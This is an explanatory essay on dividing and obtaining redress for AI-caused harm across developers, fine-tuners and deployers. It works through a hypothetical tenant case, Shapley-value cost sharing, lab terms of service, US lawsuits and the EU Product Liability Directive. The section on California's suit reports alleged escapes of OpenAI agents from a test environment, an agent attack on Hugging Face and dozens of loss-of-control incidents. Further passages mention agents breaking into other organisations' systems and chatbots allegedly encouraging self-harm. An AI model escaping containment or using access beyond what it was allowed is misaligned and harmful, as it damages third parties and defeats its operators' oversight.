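The lab can't contact the tenants because it doesn't know who they are. It can warn the software firm, which can search its records for questions about deadlines and pass the results to the charity. The charity has the tenants' names and phone numbers. A lab's incident plan should include this search as a separate step. The search should begin before the root-cause analysis is finished, because tenants need to hear that their court date may be wrong while there is still time to correct it, even if the cause isn't yet known.

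## Choosing the remedy and dividing it between companies

Suppose the lab, the software firm and the charity in the tenant case all accept that they contributed to the loss. They still have to settle what the tenant should get, who can provide it and who pays. Principle 22 contains no formula for dividing the cost.

### Which company can deliver which remedy

A company's place in the supply chain largely determines what it can put right. A deployer can reverse a decision it made about someone, a fine-tuner can correct its data, and a developer can retrain the model, warn all its customers or withdraw a version.

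| Form of remedy | Who can usually deliver it | In the tenant case |
|---|---|---|
| Restitution | The deployer | The charity helps the tenant ask the court to reopen the case |
| Compensation | Any company with money | One or more of the three pay towards the $12,000 |
| Rehabilitation | The deployer, though others can pay for it | The charity arranges debt or housing advice |
| Satisfaction | Each company, for its own mistake | The lab admits that it had received reports of wrong deadlines |
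| Guarantee of non-repetition | Each company, for its own fault | The charity restores the lawyer's check, the firm updates its rules and the lab warns its customers |

Restitution should come first if there is still time, because it can reduce the amount the companies owe. If the court reopened the case and the tenant recovered $5,000, the companies would have to cover the remaining $7,000 between them, plus the cost of the lawyer.

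Some repairs need several companies. BSR gives the example of a chatbot that produces hate speech. Stopping it may take new safety filters in the app, more fine-tuning and a cleaner dataset, which are jobs for different companies. Similarly, if the lab retrains its model, the housing assistant won't improve by itself, because the software firm built it from the older version. The firm has to train a new copy on the current rules and test it.

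The company best able to repair harm may not owe the most remedy. The lab could warn every customer in an afternoon and protect far more tenants than the charity could. But it can do so because of its position in the supply chain, which has little to do with how much it contributed to this loss. The software firm probably contributed more, but changing its data now won't help this tenant.

Choosing the remedy and dividing it between companies are separate questions. Treating them as one could make the lab pay for everyone's mistakes because it has the most technical power, or let it offer a better model instead of money.

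### How market power affects redress

A company that can deliver a remedy may still refuse unless somebody can put pressure on it. Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, explore this with an invented health-care example. They distinguish four responses to a harm:

- recourse stops it;
- repair corrects it, with the aim of returning the person to their earlier position;
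- reparation compensates for it;
- prevention heads it off before it occurs.

Repair is close to restitution in the UN's list, and reparation is close to compensation. Hopkins and colleagues leave out acknowledgement because they treat it as a precondition for redress. In their view, redress must also be technically, financially and legally achievable, and the companies involved must agree to it or face enough pressure to accept it.

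In the example, a hospital uses one company's tool to turn doctors' speech into text and another company's model to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A health-record platform passes data between them. The speech company releases an update that works better overall but makes errors on some medical terms when doctors have certain accents. The sepsis model then gets less accurate records and wrongly estimates some patients' risk. Doctors respond less to dangerous cases, and several hospitals drop the sepsis model. Its maker loses customers because of the speech company's update, and may not know that the speech company is involved.

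Hopkins and colleagues then place this chain in three kinds of market.

| Market | Stopping the harm | Repairing the fault | Getting compensation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical integration: one company runs the whole chain and competes with similar companies | The hospital may be unable to drop one feature, and replacing the whole system is expensive | Easier, because one company controls every part | The company can keep evidence to itself and blame the hospital, though comparison with its rivals may help prove fault |
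| Horizontal integration: one company supplies all the models, while the platform and hospitals are independent | The hospital may have to give up both models | Tests can trace the fault, but one customer's complaint may not be enough to make the company act | Possible in court, but the hospital has little bargaining power |
| Free market: many small companies compete | The hospital can switch to another sepsis model, though it may rely on the same speech tool | Difficult unless companies disclose what their products depend on | The hospital can demand refunds and better contracts, but may struggle to prove who was at fault |

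The comparison suggests that when one company controls several parts of the chain, it can find and fix a fault more easily, but its customers have less power to make it pay. Competition gives customers more power, but they may not know which company to hold responsible.

Hopkins and colleagues acknowledge that they did no interviews, surveys or fieldwork. Their analysis gives reasons to expect certain problems but can't show how common they are. Real markets are also mixed. The charity might, for instance, have a wide choice of housing assistants but find that most run on models from the same few labs.

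A more serious weakness for remedy is that the analysis treats hospitals and patients as a single group. A hospital can threaten to change suppliers, but a patient who was treated too late has no such leverage and gains nothing when the hospital switches. Likewise, the charity could cancel its contract for the assistant, but that would not compensate the tenant.

The paper's tables also class reparation for the sepsis company's lost income as "irrelevant" in all three markets, although the text says the company may seek it. Such a claim looks very relevant in a free market, where the speech tool comes from a separate business.

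### Several liability, joint liability and contribution

When several companies are legally responsible for one loss, the rules for collecting compensation can matter as much as the size of each company's share.

Under several liability, each company pays only its own share. If a court put the charity's share at 30%, the tenant could collect 30% of the $12,000 loss from the charity and would have to pursue the others for the rest. Under joint and several liability, the tenant could collect the full $12,000 from any one of them. A company that paid more than its share could then seek the excess from the others through a contribution claim.

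If a company disappears or runs out of money, its share of the compensation is lost to the tenant under several liability and falls on the remaining companies under joint liability. Joint liability seems fairer in this respect, because all the companies made mistakes and the tenant made none. But it can be hard on a rich company with a small share, because claimants will go after that company first. Labs might respond by refusing to sell to small firms or, more usefully, by checking that their customers could pay for any harm they cause.

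Many American states have adopted compromises. California keeps joint liability for economic losses, like the tenant's, but not for pain and suffering. In Texas, a company is generally liable for the whole loss only if it bears more than half of the responsibility.

None of this determines what each company's share should be. In a report for Mozilla (2025), the law professor Beatriz Botero Arcila proposes that companies along the AI chain share responsibility where someone can demonstrate fault. She would also make evidence easier to access, lighten or reverse the burden of proof, and apply stricter liability in some cases. *AI Liability Along the Value Chain* (2025) suggests that courts consider factors including each company's expertise, whether a supplier should have foreseen the use, how far each company participated in the outcome, and the stage at which a precaution would have been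 most efficient.

These factors are sensible but can point to different companies. In the tenant case, the lab has the most expertise, but the software firm could arguably have taken the most efficient precaution by looking up the current court rules. A court would still have to decide how much weight to give each factor.

### What the developers' business terms say

Companies can also agree in advance, by contract, who will bear a loss. They do this through indemnities, which are promises to cover another company's costs if an outsider makes a claim against it, and through caps on what one company can recover from the other.

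Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* and OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) offer business customers an indemnity for intellectual property claims, for example if a publisher alleges that an output infringes its copyright. Neither document offers an indemnity for false answers. The table adds the main liability clauses, and OpenAI's come from the May 2025 version of its services agreement.

| Term | Anthropic | OpenAI |
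|---|---|---|
| The lab covers claims about | Intellectual property | Intellectual property |
| The customer covers claims about | Its inputs and other data, or use that breaks the usage policy and certain other rules | Its applications, its content, or use that breaks the agreement |
| Cap on liability | The fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months | The same |
| Main exceptions to the cap | Indemnities | Indemnities, gross negligence and wilful misconduct |
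| Accuracy of outputs | The customer must judge whether outputs suit its purpose and tell users to check facts | The customer is solely responsible for evaluating accuracy |

OpenAI replaced that agreement in January 2026. According to ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms and publishes AI-written summaries of them, the new version keeps the 12-month cap and the intellectual property indemnity. ConductAtlas also describes a clause that makes customers bear the cost of third-party claims arising from their use of the services.

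Even the intellectual property indemnities have large exceptions. OpenAI's doesn't apply if the customer ignored a relevant safety feature, changed the output or combined it with another company's product. Anthropic's has similar exceptions for modifications and combinations. A software firm that builds its own product on a model could easily lose coverage under one of these exceptions.

The terms also restrict how customers should use the models. OpenAI says its services are not intended for diagnosing or treating any health condition. It does sell a version of ChatGPT for healthcare, but users must verify the information it provides and exercise their own professional judgment. OpenAI's financial tools are for information only. Customers who let an AI agent act on their behalf are responsible for what it does.

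Such clauses let a lab argue that somebody else should have checked the answer, but they also make it harder for the lab to claim that it couldn't have foreseen the harm. A general notice that outputs may be false is a poor substitute for a specific warning. Every customer gets the same notice, so the software firm could not have learned from it that people had repeatedly reported wrong legal deadlines.

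The tenant never agreed to these terms, so the cap normally wouldn't limit a claim by the tenant against the lab. It would limit what the software firm could recover from the lab afterwards. Anthropic's cap covers negligence and applies even to foreseeable damage, as far as the law allows.

There is a reasonable case for a cap. If a small firm pays a lab $900 a year, the lab can't sensibly accept unlimited liability for whatever the firm builds. The firm knows its own product better and can set its prices accordingly. But Hopkins and colleagues point out that customers of a few dominant providers may have no power to negotiate, so the terms may not be ones that both sides thought fair. A cap based on fees also doesn't depend on fault, so a lab that did nothing about reports of an error for months could get the same limit as one that warned everybody the next day.

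### Dividing the tenant's $12,000 with the Shapley value

If the companies had no contract covering how to divide the loss, they could divide it according to how much each one's fault added to the risk. But the risk a fault adds depends on which other faults were already there. For example, the charity's missing check adds very little risk if the assistant is reliable, but a great deal if it isn't.

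The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide the gains from cooperation, deals with this by averaging. The method adds the faults one at a time and assigns each company the increase in risk from its own fault. A company's final share is the average of its increases over every possible order.

The invented chances of harm are:

| Faults present | Chance that the tenant suffers the loss |
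|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| Lab only (no warning) | 0 |
| Firm only (outdated rules) | 0.10 |
| Charity only (no lawyer's check) | 0 |
| Lab and firm | 0.20 |
| Lab and charity | 0.05 |
| Firm and charity | 0.60 |
| All three | 0.80 |

The lawyer here is less reliable than the one in the replay example. Restoring the check cuts the risk from 0.80 to 0.20, so it prevents 75% of the losses instead of 95%.

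Three faults can be ordered in six ways. In one order, the firm's fault comes first and adds 0.10 to the risk. The charity's comes next and raises the risk to 0.60, so it adds 0.50. The lab's silence comes last and adds the remaining 0.20.

| Order of arrival | Lab adds | Firm adds | Charity adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab, firm, charity | 0 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Lab, charity, firm | 0 | 0.75 | 0.05 |
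| Firm, lab, charity | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Firm, charity, lab | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Charity, lab, firm | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Charity, firm, lab | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0 |
| **Average** | **0.092** | **0.417** | **0.292** |
| **Share of $12,000** | **$1,375** | **$6,250** | **$4,375** |

The averages add up to the total risk of 0.80. Because the loss happened, the companies divide all of it in proportion to their averages. The lab's share is 0.55/6 divided by 0.80, or about 11.5% ($1,375).

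A simpler method would measure how much the risk would fall if each fault alone were removed. It would fall by 0.20 for the lab's fault, 0.75 for the firm's and 0.60 for the charity's. These figures add up to 1.55, almost twice the actual risk, because the faults depend on each other and the method counts the same risk more than once. The replay percentages added up to 188% for the same reason.

The lab pays the least, but it still pays a share, even though its silence alone could not have hurt the tenant. If the lab had warned its customers and taken other reasonable precautions, it would only be linked to the loss and would owe no share. The firm would then owe $7,000 and the charity $5,000.

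### If the software firm can't pay

Now suppose the software firm is insolvent and has no insurance. The tenant's position depends on the liability rule.

| Situation | Lab pays | Firm pays | Charity pays | Tenant receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three can pay | $1,375 | $6,250 | $4,375 | $12,000 |
| Firm insolvent, several liability | $1,375 | $0 | $4,375 | $5,750 |
| Firm insolvent, joint liability | $2,870 | $0 | $9,130 | $12,000 |

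Several liability leaves $6,250 unpaid. With joint liability, the tenant can collect everything from either the lab or the charity, and the last row assumes the two then split that $6,250 in proportion to their shares. This more than doubles the charity's bill, even though the lab could probably afford the extra money much more easily.

The Texas compromise would work badly here. If a court adopted the Shapley shares, only the firm, at 52%, would bear more than half of the responsibility, so it alone would be liable for the whole loss, and it is the one company with no money.

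Contracts could change the result even if the firm were solvent. Suppose the firm paid the tenant the full $12,000 and then asked the lab for its $1,375 share. If the contract capped the lab's liability at the previous 12 months' fees, and those fees came to $900, the cap could reduce the firm's claim to $900. Under wording like that in OpenAI's 2025 agreement, the lab might argue that the firm should cover the lab's whole share, since the tenant's claim concerned the firm's own application.

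This makes no difference to the tenant once they've been paid. But it could affect later tenants, because a lab that can pass all its costs to its customers has less reason to warn those customers about a fault.

### Where the numbers would come from

In a real dispute, there would be decent evidence for some of the numbers. A replay can estimate how often the assistant gives the wrong date with the old rules and with the corrected ones. The charity's files might show how many mistakes its lawyer used to catch. A sample of past cases could show how often tenants learned the right deadline another way.

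The effect of a warning from the lab is much harder to estimate, because a replay can't test it. An expert could look at how the firm handled earlier warnings, or how the lab's other customers reacted to similar ones, but the result would still be partly a guess. The lab's share depends heavily on this estimate. The example assumes that a warning would have cut the risk from 0.80 to 0.60. If it would have cut the risk to 0.20, the shares become $3,375 for the lab, $5,250 for the firm and $3,375 for the charity, so the lab would owe almost two and a half times as much.

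The Berkman Klein Center (2025), a research centre at Harvard, quotes Botero Arcila as saying that the opacity and technical complexity of AI systems generally make it difficult to trace each company's contribution to harm.

The Shapley value is fair in a limited, mathematical sense. The shares add up to the whole, faults that always add the same risk get the same share, and a fault that never adds any risk gets no share. These properties don't guarantee that the inputs are accurate. The formula also doesn't account for what each company knew. The lab had received reports of the fault, while the firm may simply have forgotten to update its rules. Many people would think the lab's conduct was worse than an 11.5% share suggests.

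For a loss of $12,000, the experts could easily cost more than the amount in dispute. It would be more practical for the companies to pay the tenant promptly, $4,000 each, and for any company that thinks its share is too high to produce evidence and recover the difference from the others. The tenant wouldn't have to wait while the companies argued about what a warning would have done.

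## Going to court or to a regulator

If the companies won't pay voluntarily, a court can make them. But a company that contributed to a harm under Principle 22 may not be liable under national law. In the United States, people harmed by AI mostly sue for negligence or product liability. Many important questions are still open because the best-known cases have settled or are still in progress.

### What a claimant has to prove

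In negligence, the claimant must show that the company owed them a duty of care, that it was careless, that its carelessness caused the harm, and that the law compensates that kind of harm. In product liability, the claimant must instead show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm. In principle, a company can be liable for a defective product however careful it was. This could help people who get nothing under the Guiding Principles because every company took reasonable precautions.

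Product liability and negligence differ less in practice than in principle. A product can be defective because one copy came out wrong, because the design is unsafe, or because it lacks a proper warning. Faulty copies are rare in software. For an unsafe design, many American courts ask whether the company could reasonably have chosen a safer one, which is close to asking whether it was careful. All language models sometimes give false answers, so one false answer doesn't prove that a model is defective. A plaintiff would have a stronger case by showing that the lab knew of a recurring error and didn't warn anyone, or that it left out a safeguard its competitors used.

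#### Whether a model is a product

Product liability developed for physical goods. In 1991, a US federal appeals court ruled that two people who had become critically ill after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms couldn't bring a product liability claim against the publisher, because the ideas in a book are not a product. But the court accepted that aeronautical charts are products, since pilots use them as technical tools, and it suggested that software that fails to do its job might be a product too.

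A chatbot resembles both the mushroom book and the chart. A complaint that an app lets children in without checking their age is about how the software works, while a complaint that it stated the wrong court deadline is about information. In the second case, the company can compare itself to the book's publisher.

#### Harm that depends on someone else's choice

Model output usually does harm only when a person acts on it. Courts are reluctant to hold a company liable for what somebody else freely chose to do, unless the company could have foreseen it.

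Going to court is hardest for claimants when the user commits a crime. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* describes a suit by a woman who alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. OpenAI wants the court to dismiss the suit, arguing that it could not have known about the gunman's plans and had no legal duty to give a warning that might have stopped him.

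The connection is more direct when users follow advice. A Florida pastor alleges that inaccurate medical advice from ChatGPT led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism (Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*). The parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medication that was keeping her alive (Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). If these allegations are true, the users did what people can be expected to do with medical advice. The caseworker in the tenant case also acted as expected in passing on a deadline from an assistant that the charity had bought for that purpose.

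### Garcia v. Character Technologies

The best-known ruling on a supplier's liability comes from a case brought by Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son died by suicide in 2024 after months of conversations with characters on Character.AI, a companion chatbot app. She sued the company behind the app, its two founders and Google, where the founders had previously worked.

In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims go ahead. The judge treated the app as a product where the claims concerned its design, such as its failure to confirm users' ages, but not where they concerned the ideas expressed in the conversations. She also declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as speech protected by the First Amendment.

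The judge allowed a claim against Google as the maker of a component, although Google had argued that it neither made nor ran the app. Garcia alleged that Google had contributed the underlying technology and helped to build it into the app. The judge also allowed a claim that Google had aided and abetted Character.AI's wrongdoing. This may be the most important part of the ruling for general-purpose models, because a lab whose model runs inside another company's product is in a similar position. But Google's alleged involvement was unusually close, and a lab that sells the same access to thousands of firms could argue that it takes no part in designing their products.

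The ruling did not establish that anyone had done anything wrong, because a court deciding whether to dismiss a case this early assumes that the claimant's allegations are true. In January 2026, the companies agreed to settle this case and several brought by other families, on terms they did not disclose. As a result, no court will decide in Garcia's case whether the app was defective or whether Google was liable for it.

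Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026), Disney is starting the bidding for a licence to Character.AI's technology at $20 million. A bankruptcy filing normally pauses lawsuits against the company, and people with unpaid claims must share whatever is left with other creditors. Anyone who still has a claim over the app therefore has a strong reason to sue a richer supplier as well.

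### Raine v. OpenAI

In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide that April, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. They allege that ChatGPT gave their son information about suicide, discouraged him from confiding in his family and offered to help him write a suicide note. They also allege that OpenAI's systems flagged hundreds of his messages for self-harm but never ended the conversation, and that the company cut short its safety testing of GPT-4o to release it sooner.

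OpenAI denied responsibility in November 2025. It said that, to the extent that anything caused the death, the cause was at least partly misuse of ChatGPT. OpenAI pointed to its terms, under which anyone younger than 18 needs a parent's consent, nobody may use the service for self-harm, and users should not treat its output as their only source of truth. It also said that ChatGPT had urged Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that his suicidal thoughts began long before he started using it.

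The misuse defence looks fairly weak, because American product liability law generally expects companies to guard against misuse they can foresee. If OpenAI's systems monitored for signs of self-harm, the company must have expected some users to talk about it. The terms might carry some weight as a warning, but a teenager in distress is unlikely to have read them, and minors can often cancel contracts. OpenAI's causation argument is more serious, because the parents may have to show that their son would probably have lived if ChatGPT had responded differently, and replaying a model cannot test that.

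No verdict in the case seems to have become public by early December 2026. Other claimants have since brought similar cases. Tech Justice Law (2026), an organisation that represents many of them, announced three suits in October: one over the death of a 15-year-old boy and two by adults who say months of conversation with ChatGPT led to psychosis. It expects the three suits to join the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, a proceeding in San Francisco that coordinates many of the suits, so each claimant should not have to argue the same technical points alone.

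### Section 230 and free speech

Section 230, part of a 1996 American law, stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of material that someone else provided. It has defeated many claims against social networks. A chatbot is different because it composes its own answers. *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026) reports that courts have rejected Section 230 defences for chatbots.

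The Garcia ruling does not settle the Section 230 question, since Character.AI based its motion to dismiss on free speech. A company might have a better Section 230 argument if its product mainly quotes other websites. For instance, if the housing assistant had copied a wrong deadline word for word from a court's page, the software firm could argue that the court had provided the information.

Free speech may be the stronger defence. People have a right to receive information as well as to give it, and making a lab liable for every harmful idea in a conversation might push the lab into blocking lawful discussion. The Garcia judge tried to avoid this by distinguishing an app's design from the ideas in it. But that distinction is hard to apply to a language model, because its design and training determine what it writes.

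### Lawsuits by American states

State governments have brought some of the largest cases. The table gives their allegations, which are unproven.

| Filed in 2026 | Who sued OpenAI | Main allegations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 June | Florida | ChatGPT is a dangerous product that contributed to mass shootings and drove users to suicide |
| 14 October | Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia | OpenAI claimed its products were safe when they were harmful, and used children's data without proper consent |
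| 16 November | California | OpenAI tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about it |

Florida also wants to hold Altman personally liable, and Stan puts the potential penalties in the billions. The eight October suits are separate but coordinated. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that they share lawyers and contain long identical passages. Most of the examples in the suits involve physical harm, but the suits also mention financial harm, including from poor tax advice, which is the closest any of these cases comes to the tenant's problem.

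The states can avoid much of the difficulty with causation by concentrating on what OpenAI said about safety. A state that sues over deceptive marketing generally doesn't have to prove that a particular answer injured a particular person. It can also demand documents before it sues, which few individuals can do.

#### California's case over the Hugging Face break-in

California sued OpenAI over its agents' July attack on Hugging Face. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI allegedly used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous and missed or ignored signs that they had escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI obstructed the state's investigation by providing little more than public information and redacted messages.

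California relies on its Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance, which covers interference with rights that a community shares. OpenAI allegedly told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of agents, but had disclosed only 27 publicly (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). OpenAI replied that it was working on the problem and that the case targets something "every major AI lab" faces (The Straits Times, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, 2026). This reply may help OpenAI a little, since common practice is some evidence of what counts as reasonable care, but a whole industry can be careless.

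California is seeking penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of the two named defendants. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each defendant, the total would be $400,000. Counting every misleading statement to every customer as a violation could make it far higher.

The people and companies harmed might receive little of this money. California also wants OpenAI to return money it obtained improperly, but that would mostly benefit people who had paid OpenAI, whereas Hugging Face's loss was the cost of repairing its systems. The state's case could still help Hugging Face by bringing out evidence for a private claim.

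#### European regulators

The European Commission's powers to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2026. About three weeks later, it began asking labs how they comply, Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, told Jahangir (2026) in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*. The Commission is also looking into the incidents in which OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents got into other organisations' systems. Like the American cases, these inquiries could change what the labs do, but don't compensate anyone.

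### What courts have said about deployers

Deployers are usually easier to hold responsible than developers. In 2022, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about bereavement fares after his grandmother died. The chatbot told him he could buy a full-price ticket and claim the discount within 90 days. The airline's actual policy did not allow this, and Air Canada refused when he asked for the money.

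Air Canada argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. The British Columbia tribunal hearing the case rejected this argument in 2024, calling it "a remarkable submission" (PYMNTS, *Courts to Companies*, 2026). The airline also pointed out that another page of its website gave the correct policy, but the tribunal saw no reason why a customer should know to trust one part of the site over another. It found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate and ordered it to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

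The decision is important mainly as an example, since it comes from a small-claims tribunal and doesn't bind other courts. Moffatt sued only the airline, so the tribunal didn't decide what the chatbot's supplier might owe. He won even though he had lost money rather than suffered an injury, which is encouraging for the tenant.

Later rulings on companies that supply AI systems have been mixed. In 2024, a federal judge in California let a job applicant's discrimination claim proceed against Workday, which supplies hiring software, on the theory that employers had handed part of their hiring decisions to it. A supplier may therefore be directly liable when a deployer delegates decisions to its software. But in 2025, a court in Georgia rejected a defamation claim against OpenAI by Mark Walters, a radio host. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that Walters had been accused of embezzlement.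 OpenAI had warned users about errors, the journalist had not believed the accusation, and Walters could not show that it had harmed him.

The general warnings that helped OpenAI there would help less in a case like the tenant's, because the caseworker did believe the answer. They would also do little for an affected person who never saw them.

### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

Europe has gone further than the United States in settling whether software is a product. The Product Liability Directive that EU lawmakers adopted in October 2024 expressly covers software, including AI systems. According to a European Parliament summary, it replaces a 1985 directive and will apply to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. Some national laws also cover products placed on the market on 9 December itself.

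The old rules still cover products placed on the EU market before the new directive starts to apply, but a substantial modification or update after that date may bring them under the new directive, according to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). This could happen quickly with AI models because labs update them often.

#### Who can be liable

According to DataGuidance's *EU* notice on the directive, the developer of an AI system counts as its manufacturer. So does a company that sells somebody else's system under its own brand. The directive also covers component makers, which makes it a good fit for general-purpose models.

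| Company | Likely position under the directive | A possible defence |
|---|---|---|
| Lab | Maker of a component, the model | The defect came from the design of the finished product |
| Fine-tuner | Manufacturer of the finished product, or of a model it has substantially modified | The defect lay in a part that it had not modified |
| Deployer | Usually outside the directive if it only uses the product | It did not sell the product under its own name |
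| EU importer or representative | Liable alongside a manufacturer based outside the EU | The product was not defective |

The importer matters because most of the leading labs are American. Someone injured in Europe may be able to sue a company there instead of going to a Californian court. Companies liable for the same damage are jointly and severally liable, and none can use its terms of service to exclude or limit that liability in advance.

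The directive doesn't cover free and open-source software that its developer supplies outside any commercial activity. This could protect a university that publishes a model's weights. A firm that builds the model into a commercial product can still be liable for defects in the model, so such firms have a good reason to test what they download.

#### Disclosure and presumptions

The injured person still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. But once they present a plausible claim, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. The court can also presume some facts unless the company disproves them. Wolf Theiss' *EU Product Liability Directive Tracker 2026* (2026) and Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues (2025), in *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules*, describe the main presumptions:

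| The court presumes | If |
|---|---|
| A defect | The company fails to disclose evidence as ordered, breaches mandatory safety rules, or sells a product that obviously malfunctions in foreseeable use |
| Causation | The product is defective and the damage is of a kind that such a defect typically causes |
| A defect, causation or both | Technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, and the claimant shows that the defect or the link is likely |

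The last presumption could make a great difference in AI cases, because hardly anyone outside a lab can explain why a model gave a particular answer. The disclosure rule is weaker, because a court can order a company to hand over only the evidence it has. A lab that deleted a conversation after 30 days under its normal policy might escape that rule's presumption, although the injured person would be just as short of evidence.

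#### Which countries are ready

The directive applies only through national law, which each EU country must pass by 9 December 2026. Several will probably miss the deadline. Croatia, Hungary and Slovakia have passed their laws, according to Wolf Theiss, and Freeman and colleagues add Lithuania. Germany's parliament passed its law in October, according to *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Nicolas (2026) confirms in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* that the German law will cover apps and AI systems from 9 December.

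In late 2026, Austria, Bulgaria, the Czech Republic, Poland and Romania still had only drafts or bills. The Netherlands, Denmark, Finland, Sweden and Cyprus had published bills by August. People generally can't enforce a directive directly against a private company, so a delay can leave them with the old rules. To avoid this, Bulgaria's draft would apply retroactively if parliament passes it late.

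Countries mostly can't make the rules stricter or looser, but they have some choices, such as whether to keep the "development risk" defence. This protects a manufacturer if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. Germany and the Netherlands are among the countries keeping it, while Finland's draft leaves it out. Labs will probably rely on this defence when a model does something unexpected, but it should fail if users had already reported the fault.

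### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In 2022, the European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, to help people who sue over AI under national negligence rules. It would have let courts presume, in some cases, that a company's fault had led to the AI's output. It would also have let them order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems.

The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of its drive to simplify EU law and make Europe more competitive, according to *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission also saw no prospect of agreement between EU governments and the European Parliament.

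The incidents of 2026 reopened the argument, and in October Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared harmful AI to an exploding phone charger and asked for a law that also covers testing and development. Arba Kokalari, of the centre-right, replied that the AI Act is already a full rulebook, parts of which are not yet in force.

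Van Sparrentak has identified a real gap in the Product Liability Directive, which compensates only natural persons and covers only products that have reached the market or come into use. The directive would not have helped Hugging Face, because it is a company and an internal research model did most of the damage to its systems. Kokalari's argument about the AI Act is less convincing here, because the Act gives harmed people no claim for compensation. Stanciuc reports that even Altman has suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

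### What courts can order besides money

Damages help the person who sued, but the company can pay them and leave the product unchanged. *Designing Technology Remedies*, a framework that Tech Justice Law launched in May 2026 with two university centres, draws on nearly 100 earlier remedies from consumer protection, public health, civil rights and technology cases. It groups remedies into prevention, mitigation and governance. For an AI lab, these might include orders like the following, which are illustrations:

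| Type | Possible order | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Prevention | Keep a feature away from children until it passes safety tests | Deciding which tests are good enough |
| Mitigation | Warn everyone who received a certain kind of wrong answer | The lab may not know who they are |
| Governance | Pay for an independent monitor with access to incident records | Finding experts who don't depend on the industry |

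Peter Chapman of the Knight-Georgetown Institute, one of the partners, says that cases over tobacco, medicines and e-cigarettes suggest that lasting change typically takes both money and court-ordered changes in conduct. This seems plausible, but the framework could not draw on a large set of AI cases. Tech Justice Law also sues AI companies, so it has an interest in courts having broad powers.

Regulators have sometimes ordered companies to delete their models. In 2021, the US Federal Trade Commission required Everalbum, a photo app company, to delete facial recognition models it had built with users' pictures without proper consent. The same order would be drastic for a general-purpose model that thousands of businesses depend on, and it would not remove copies that people had already downloaded.

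A court order can also come too late, because a lawsuit can take years and a lab may replace its model within months. An order to repair GPT-4o would do little if OpenAI had already withdrawn it. Courts would do better to specify a result, such as a maximum error rate on certain questions, and have someone test each new model against it.

The Dutch order against Grok shows that a court can act within months when the order is narrow. In this case, the judge did not have to decide how xAI should redesign its model.

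### Senate proposals and the case against wide liability

Americans for Responsible Innovation points out that no US federal law specifically requires chatbot companies to test for harm to children or guard against it. The group wants Congress to create a duty of care towards minors, with published test results. In autumn 2026, several senators from both parties called for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced AI models when someone misuses them (Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*). They argued that liability would give companies more reason to prevent attacks by rogue agents.

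Two Senate bills from 2025 would change when people can sue AI developers. The AI LEAD Act, by Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would treat AI systems as products and let people harmed by them sue the developers in federal court. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would protect developers from some claims when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their models, as long as the developers publish enough information about how the models work. Neither bill seems to have become law.

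There is a good case against making developers liable for too much. A lab earns perhaps a few cents from an answer that saves someone thousands of dollars, but under broad liability it could have to pay for the whole loss when an answer is wrong. Its safest response would be to stop its model from answering legal and medical questions, which would also remove the many correct answers that nobody sues over. People who can afford a lawyer would hardly notice, but a tenant who can't might lose the only advice they had.

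Deployers are also often better placed to prevent harm. The charity could have kept its lawyer, and the software firm could have checked the current rules. Both might take less care if they expected the lab to pay. Small developers might be unable to get insurance, which would leave the market to a few large companies. Criminal liability for misuse would be especially harsh on a developer that had taken every reasonable precaution.

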